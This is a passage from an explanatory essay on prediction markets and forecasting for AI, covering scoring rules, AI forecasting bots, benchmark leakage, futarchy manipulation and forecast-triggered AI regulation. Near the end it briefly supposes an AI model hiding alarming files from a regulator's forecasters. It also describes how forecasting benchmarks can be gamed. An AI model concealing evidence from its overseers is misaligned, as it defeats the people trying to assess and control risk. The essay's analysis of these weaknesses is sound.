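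Kalshi's ban on traders with influence over an event would also cover a manager who could delay a launch past a deadline. Such bans keep useful information out of forecasts, because the people they exclude know more than anyone else about the next few months of AI progress. On Manifold, which uses play money, employees' bets might do more good than harm, but their employers may still object to the leak.

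### Questions that outlast the bettors' patience

The most important questions about AI are often about the 2030s or later, and a trader who corrects the price of such a question has to wait years for her money. Consider an event that everyone knows is impossible. If the Yes price is p, a No share costs 1 − p and eventually pays $1. Buying it beats a savings account only if p is higher than:

1 − 1/(1 + r)^T

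Here r is the interest rate and T is the number of years until the question resolves. At 4% interest, the price of the impossible event could stay as high as this without giving anyone a reason to correct it:

| Years until resolution | Highest stable price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 54% |

If everyone agreed that an event had a 50% chance of happening within ten years, the price could stay anywhere between 34% and 66%. Traders can sell early if others come to agree with them, but they can't count on it.

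Manifold's older interest-free loans addressed this. A trader got practically all of her stake back within a year, so she lost almost nothing by waiting ten years. But some borrowers may never repay, and only a play-money platform can make such loans cheaply. A real-money exchange that lent someone $1,000 for ten years would give up about $480 in interest.

Loans don't help with questions that nobody will ever score. A trader who bets on human extinction can't collect, and no one can observe what would have happened if a government had adopted a different policy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a method for such cases in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, the best way to predict the median is to look for the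 truth too.

Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve, and forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded with an ordinary proper score. They then used it to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute used it for the long-range questions in a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI. The accuracy results are encouraging, but they can't show that the method works on the questions it is meant for, since nobody can check those answers.

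Reciprocal scoring has an obvious weakness. It rewards agreement, so a forecaster's private evidence can improve her score only if she thinks the other group has it too. If she has good private evidence for 20% but expects the other group's median to be 5%, she expects a squared error of (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225 for reporting her honest view and zero for reporting 5%.

Two groups could also cheat by agreeing on an arbitrary number. Keeping them apart prevents a private deal, but they can still coordinate if both have seen the same famous estimate. Someone who wants a high or low official forecast could try to publish that estimate. One dishonest member can't do much alone, because a single extreme answer hardly moves the median of a large group.

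### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make many of the forecasts. In spring 2026 Metaculus compared its team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots scored 1.25 points per question lower, a difference that could easily have been chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

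By summer the gap was 0.26. Wilson adds that professionals held six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, losing to the professionals by 12 points per question.

Metaculus designed the comparison to block several of the exploits described earlier. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the comparison's 99 questions couldn't earn a bot a place on the team. It ranked individual bots by total score, which stopped a bot that had answered only 51 questions from finishing near the top because of its high average.

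Results elsewhere are similar. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasting systems, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. In October 2025, the institute had projected from a trend line that this would happen in November 2026.

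All these tests used questions whose answers nobody knew yet. Earlier claims that AI had matched the best humans mostly relied on backtesting, which means giving a model old questions and trying to hide the answers. This is much quicker than waiting for events, but Paleka and colleagues found several ways for the answers to leak:

- **The choice of question.** If a test in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be No, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a Yes yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers like this.
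- **The search engine.** A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, still gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began.
- **The model's memory.** OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official knowledge limit of October 2023. When the researchers told it that the limit was November, it gave the date of a presidential meeting on November 15. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit.
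- **Questions written from the news.** One dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would ask that unless it had happened. A small language model from 2021, trained on such questions but given no news, chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time.

These results can be fragile, as one well-known claim shows. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus' analyses, a 2024 paper reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for its AI system on 177 old questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The researchers had statistically adjusted the AI's forecasts but not the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the AI scored 0.0999 and lost, and the result did not hold up on a different set of questions.

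### Copied prices and lucky bets

A model can also match the crowd's forecast by looking it up. Manifold users have been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they have explained their reasoning on the page. A bot that finds the page can repeat the price. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every bot the market price and measuring only how much the bot improves on it. Copying then earns nothing, as under Sempere and Lawsen's proposal for skipped questions.

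Selective betting is harder to prevent. Paleka and colleagues illustrate it with a long series of coin flips. Someone has secretly chosen either a set of coins that land heads two-thirds of the time or a set that land tails two-thirds of the time, with equal chances. Here is the expected log score per flip for three forecasters:

| Forecast for heads on every flip | Coins favor heads | Coins favor tails | Average |
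|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecast of 50% has the best average score, but over a long series one of the gamblers almost always beats it, whichever coins were chosen. More flips don't help, because they all depend on the same hidden choice. Similarly, many questions about politics in 2025 depended on who had won the 2024 election, so a bot that treated one result as certain had a good chance of topping a benchmark. It is unclear whether current bots do this, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that they are consistent enough to.

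The proposed remedy is to test bots over several periods, each with a different starting date. A gambler with an even chance of guessing the hidden factor correctly in one period has only about a 3% chance of doing so in all five.

The choice of score can also mislead people. Suppose a benchmark has 50 questions about events with a 50% chance of happening and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on all the other questions has an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who answers 5% on every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions averages about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. This benchmark would be a poor way to choose a forecaster for unlikely disasters.

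Profits in a live market are stronger evidence than a backtest, because the answers don't exist yet and so can't leak. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed him. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that. But an exchange with hundreds of thousands of customers who take big risks would produce a few such winners by luck, and the losers would get less attention. Even if the profit wasn't luck, it might have come from reacting to news faster than other traders rather than from forecasting well.

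### Expecting too little

The biggest error in recent forecasts of AI doesn't seem to have been an exploit at all. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Here are some of the misses:

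| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
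| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

These errors don't seem to be exploits, because it is hard to see who gained from them. Superforecasters, researchers and members of the public made the same mistake in different settings. Todd gives a more ordinary explanation for his own misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and because he didn't know whether this would last, he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that on a steady curve, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

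Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey that asked people to forecast benchmark scores one year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

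The misses aren't independent either, because, like the coin flips, they largely depend on one hidden fact, which here is whether the faster trend would continue. Company leaders who always predict rapid progress will look like the best forecasters whenever progress is rapid, and they have a reason to predict it anyway, since doing so attracts investors. Eighteen months of results aren't enough to tell whether they had insight or were lucky.

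After seeing results, Todd had fixed both mistakes in his assumptions by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Changing a scoring rule wouldn't have corrected those mistakes. Forecasters can't learn from results in this way while they wait for a question to resolve in 2040. Reciprocal scoring could have made forecasts less accurate. Even if the other group's median for FrontierMath had been as high as Todd's 32%, a forecaster who correctly said 94% would have had a squared error of 0.38 against that median, while one who copied it would have had a perfect score.

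## Using forecasts in decisions about AI

Distorting a forecast mostly just misleads readers until a regulator, a funder or an AI company acts on it. Then anyone who shifts the forecast also influences the decision. Pushing up the price in a thinly traded prediction market by 20 points may have an expected cost of less than $100, while a month's delay to a new model could cost its developer millions.

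Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. Sempere gives the example of Ebola, where a forecast of the disease's spread affects the measures people take to contain it. AI regulation could have the same problem. Suppose a new model has a 40% chance of causing a serious cyberattack if its developer releases it as planned, and a 5% chance with extra safeguards. The regulator has promised to require the safeguards if the market price for an attack is 20% or more. No price would then be correct. At 20% or more, the regulator steps in and the true chance falls to 5%, so traders should sell. Below 20%, the regulator does nothing and the true chance stays at 40%, so traders should buy.

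The obvious solution, asking only about a release without safeguards and refunding everyone if the regulator requires them, can still distort the price. The right price is then 40%, but if the price is now 15%, a trader who knows the right price will stop buying at 19%, because at 20% the regulator acts and she gets her money back without a profit. A rival company that wants to delay the launch can push the price above 20% at no cost, since the regulator's response refunds its bets.

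### Betting on two options

Every conditional market has this refund, and it causes similar trouble when an organization uses such markets to choose between options. Suppose a foundation can fund one of two teams, A and B, to build a test for dangerous abilities in AI models. It wants the team that is more likely to finish within a year.

1. The foundation opens one market on whether Team A will finish on time if it gets the grant, and another on whether Team B will.
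2. People trade in both markets. Each price is supposed to show that team's chance of finishing if the foundation funds it.
3. On a date it has announced in advance, the foundation funds the team with the higher price.
4. It cancels the other market and returns everyone's money, because nobody will ever know whether that team would have finished.
5. A year later, the remaining market pays out according to whether the funded team finished on time.

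*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how a trader could exploit this. Its example is a manager hiring one of two developers, but the same numbers work here. The price is 60% for A and 80% for B. A trader has good evidence that A's chance is 70%, and she agrees with the 80% for B. If she only raises A's price to 70%, the foundation still chooses B, and she gets her money back without a profit. If she also lowers B's price to 65%, the foundation chooses A, the worse team. It refunds her trades against B, on which she would have expected to lose money, and she keeps her expected profit on A.

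Suppose each market pays a trader $10,000 times the amount by which she improves the price's Brier score, and charges her at the same rate if she makes it worse. Correcting A's price earns her an expected 10,000 × (0.70 − 0.60)² = $100, but only if A gets the grant. Distorting B's price loses her an expected 10,000 × (0.80 − 0.65)² = $225, but only if B gets it.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee honesty in a market like this if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision method that can give an option zero chance of being chosen. If the foundation is certain not to fund B, no payment can depend on how B would have done, so an honest forecast of B earns no more than a false one.

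### Sometimes choosing at random

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to give every option some chance and to divide each payment by the probability of choosing that option. Suppose the foundation funds the team with the higher price 95% of the time and the other team 5% of the time. It then multiplies payments for the less likely team by 1/0.05, or 20. Here is what the trader can expect to make:

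| Trader's strategy | Higher price always wins | Other team has a 5% chance | 5% chance and scaled payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects A's price only | $0 | $5 | $100 |
| Also pushes B's price down | $100 | $84 | −$125 |

The middle column shows that random choice isn't enough by itself, because she would rarely have to pay for distorting B's price. Scaling the payments raises her expected cost to 0.05 × 20 × $225 = $225, the same as in an ordinary market on B, which makes honesty the better strategy.

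But the stakes become impractically large. If the trader is honest, the foundation probably funds B and she gets nothing. In the one case in twenty where it funds A, she wins $14,000 if the team finishes and loses $26,000 if it doesn't. She therefore has to put up $26,000 for an expected gain of $100. The foundation's maximum payout on B rises from $6,400 to $128,000, and would reach $640,000 if the foundation cut the random chance to 1%.

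The foundation also has to go through with the random choice, even when that means funding a team that everyone expects to fail. Chen and colleagues admit that for a manager this is "simply not credible behavior". A regulator would find it even harder to explain approving the more dangerous of two AI models because of a dice roll. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) designed a version in which people trade shares instead of submitting probabilities. This makes the system more like a normal market, but it still requires random choices. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

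The remedy also depends on traders not caring which option wins. If the leader of Team A would gain a $500,000 grant, an expected trading loss of $225 won't stop him from pushing B's price down.

### Why a conditional price may not show cause and effect

Even if every trader is honest, comparing two conditional prices can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a regulator can delay a model's release to allow more safety work, and one in five models is dangerous. A delay halves the chance of a serious incident, from 10% to 5% for a dangerous model and from 1% to 0.5% for a safe one. Based on private test results, the regulator delays 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Traders know all this but haven't seen the test results for the latest model.

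| | If the regulator delays the model | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 69% | 3% |
| Correct price for a serious incident | 3.6% | 1.2% |

A delay halves the risk, but someone who compared the two prices would conclude that it triples the risk. Both prices are right. The price conditional on a delay is higher because a delay is evidence that the model is riskier.

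The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this point in general terms. Ten years later, Dynomight made it again in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, using the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might expect a lower share price if the board fires him, even if they think a new chief executive would do better, because the firing would suggest that the chair hates Musk enough to damage the company.

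Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, also argues that promising to follow the market doesn't solve the problem. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. An organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 a share if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. A is the better choice. But if traders expect to find out what kind of coin B is before the market closes, they should pay nearly a dollar for B now, because they win if it always lands heads and get their money back if it always lands tails and its price collapses.

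When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, traders bid B's price far above A's. Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can make people bid what they believe if bets on low-priced options are void. Two people who agreed on everything that would happen if the bet went ahead would pay the same price, even if they disagreed completely about what would happen if it didn't.

### Futarchy and its critics

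Hanson, who first proposed these markets in 1999, calls their use in government "futarchy". Voters or shareholders agree on a measure of success, and the organization adopts the proposals that traders expect to raise that measure. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to Dynomight, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are misleading. But he points out that this happens only when new information arrives after people trade and before the decision, and he thinks organizations can avoid that.

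Hanson's solutions, detailed in *Decision Selection Bias*, are to announce exactly when the decision will happen and either follow the price automatically or let the decision-makers trade, so that the price already includes what they know. If the timing is uncertain, the organization can hold a separate market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. This would make the forecasts for rejected proposals more reliable, though he concedes that those for accepted proposals could still be biased. A regulator might tolerate this randomness because it would sometimes hold back a model that seemed safe but never release one that seemed dangerous.

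Letting decision-makers trade is harder to arrange. Kalshi's rules forbid it for good reasons, and an official who has bet on one option has a personal interest in choosing it. *Carroll Mechanisms* mentions a theoretical setting in which a market works well only when some of the people who can affect the outcome are unlikely to trade.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay that takes up Dynomight's argument, contends that following the price automatically doesn't work either. For example, a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square would leave the country slightly worse off, but traders might come to believe that such a proposal passes only when the economy is strong. Anyone with good economic news would then bet on high national welfare if the bull is approved. These bets make approval more likely and confirm the belief, so the proposal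 passes despite the harm.

It is unclear how often this would happen. The essay's only large-scale example is a set of prediction markets Ford ran in the mid-2000s to forecast which car features would interest customers. Features with low market prices did even worse than those prices implied, perhaps because traders assumed that any feature Ford tested had some merit. But the economists who studied these markets learned that Ford may have canceled some of the bets instead of settling them at zero. The essay also calls the evidence circumstantial.

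One defense of futarchy, *No, Futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, relies on much less randomness. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the option you would be happiest to learn you had chosen.) The organization chooses at random in 0.1% of cases and settles the bets. In the other 99.9%, it refunds all bets and uses the prices however it likes. Traders make or lose money only when the choice is random, so the prices should reflect what each option causes. To keep traders interested, the organization offers a subsidy 1,000 times as large, such as $10 million instead of $10,000. An insurer could cover this rare payment for a little over $10,000.

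Commenters objected that traders would have to tie up large sums in bets that almost never count. The bronze-bull essay adds that such markets would be easy to manipulate. In its example, a bad contractor seeks a government contract when officials follow the market price 80% of the time and only 1% of markets settle. The contractor bets on itself and loses its stake only in the 0.5% of cases where a coin flip gives it the contract and the bets settle. For a contract worth $1 million, it could risk up to $158 million and still expect to profit. A larger subsidy would attract larger bets against the contractor, but only from people with that much money.

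*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a simpler attack on an organization whose shares are crypto tokens. A consultant asks to be paid $1 million for work that nobody needs. Tokens would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed, but it passes only if they trade for at least $1.02 in a market whose trades are canceled if the proposal fails. The consultant offers to buy tokens at $1.02. If other traders sell her 10 million and the proposal passes, she loses 4 cents on each token, or $400,000 in total, and collects $1 million. If they sell enough to defeat the proposal, she gets her money back.

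The proposed defense is to have people screen proposals first, which again requires trusting someone. One reader doubted that the attack would be so cheap, because traders would expect more raids after one succeeded. A theft of 1–2% might then lead them to value the tokens 5–10% lower, and the consultant would lose more on each token.

### A trial with grants

Optimism, a blockchain organization, tried futarchy in 2025. A play-money market and a human grants council each chose five projects for grants from the same 22 candidates. The goal was to increase the money users deposited with these projects on Optimism's network of blockchains over the next 84 days.

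According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the market and the council had two choices in common, and deposits grew by about $32.5 million more among the market's five choices than among the council's. But most of the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point below the cutoff. The market's choices included the two best performers and the worst. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* treats whether the grants caused any of this growth as a separate question.

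The forecasts were far too high. Traders predicted a total increase of $239 million for the market's five choices, while one commenter put the actual figure at about $31 million. Optimism suggested that traders had nothing to lose by being too optimistic, and that applicants had a reason to inflate their own numbers because higher forecasts won grants. It also had to remove 4,122 suspected bots, which left only 430 forecasters. The market may have been better at ranking projects than at predicting results, though with so few projects the ranking could also have been luck.

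### Forecasts in AI oversight

Several proposals would use forecasts in AI oversight, but there are few real examples, and no regulator appears to use a market price as an automatic trigger. One reason may be a lack of demand. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* raises the possibility that only bettors use these prices. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) argue for well-funded markets on AI's economic effects, about which experts disagree enormously.

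AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks, can also include forecasts. A template from METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a section for estimating when a company's models will reach higher risk tiers. It draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company that makes these estimates has an interest in the answer, although no trader can manipulate them.

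The most detailed proposal is economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). Abaluck suggests that a public agency or its contractor run a group of AI forecasters with access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if each lab carried on as planned. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

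His sample question shows how precise the wording has to be. He asks whether a biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 1, 2029, if OpenAI releases GPT-7 to outside developers before June 1, 2028, without certain safeguards. The incident counts only if the model was a substantial cause.

Nobody can check a forecaster's accuracy on events like that, so Abaluck would first test the system on more frequent ones, such as model release dates and benchmark scores. In June, he thought the best human forecasters were still ahead of AI, but Metaculus' summer results suggest the gap has nearly closed.

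A lab could exploit the system by hiding alarming files, which would lower the forecast without lowering the risk. Abaluck proposes severe penalties, including criminal liability, but he doesn't expect to catch everything, especially if an AI model does the hiding. A pause also prevents anyone from learning whether the forecast behind it was right, so an overly pessimistic forecaster may never lose points.

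He leaves open how high the number should be, though he says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action. He also concedes that a high forecast can show that action is needed without showing which action. A regulator would still need to estimate how much a pause would help.

### Checking a price before acting on it

This example uses invented numbers to show how a regulator might check a market before relying on it. A company plans to launch a model, and the regulator has until June 1 to decide whether to require extra safeguards that would cost the company $20 million. If the model is above a danger threshold, the safeguards would prevent an expected $100 million of harm, so they are worth requiring if the model has more than a 20% chance of being above it. Traders in the market are betting on whether an independent laboratory will report by July 1 that the model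 is above the threshold. The price of Yes has fallen from 22% to 12% in a week, without any public news.

The regulator should first ask who gains from the lower price. The company does, because it saves $20 million if the regulator decides against the safeguards. A competitor would gain from a higher price.

Next, it should work out how much the move cost. Suppose the market uses Manifold's fixed-payout formula, with a pool that would hold 10,000 Yes shares and 10,000 No shares at a price of 50%. Someone could have pushed the price from 22% to 12% by spending about $8,250 on No shares. If 22% was the right price, the expected loss was only about $550. For the loss to match the company's $20 million, the pool would have to be about 36,000 times as large.

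The trading history might show that one new account made the whole purchase. This is suspicious, but an employee who had seen reassuring test results would have made the same trade. The regulator can ask the exchange who owns the account and ask the company for the test results, which is quicker than inferring them from the price.

The regulator should check the resolution source too. If the laboratory publishes nothing by July 1, the question resolves No, so the company could force a No by sending the model late. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no report appears by then, regardless of how dangerous the model is. A price of 12% then implies a 12%/0.7 ≈ 17% chance that the model is above the threshold. The regulator should also make sure that the laboratory is testing the version the company will release.

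Finally, it should get estimates from people who haven't seen the price. It asks a panel of specialists, and separately a group of AI forecasters that can't access the market's page:

| Source | Chance that the model is above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Current price, adjusted for a missing report | 17% |
| Last week's price, with the same adjustment | 31% |
| Specialists | 25% |
| AI forecasters | 21% |

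The two independent estimates average 23%, which is enough to justify the safeguards. The current price would change the decision only if the regulator gave it more than about half the weight. It deserves much less, perhaps a tenth, because someone could have moved it for $550 with $20 million at stake. Giving it a tenth of the weight would bring the combined estimate to about 22%.

That is still close to 20%, so the regulator should try to get the laboratory's result before June 1. Requiring the safeguards now will cost $20 million whether or not the model needs them. With a perfectly accurate test, the regulator would require them only if the model was above the threshold, and the expected cost would fall to about $4.5 million.
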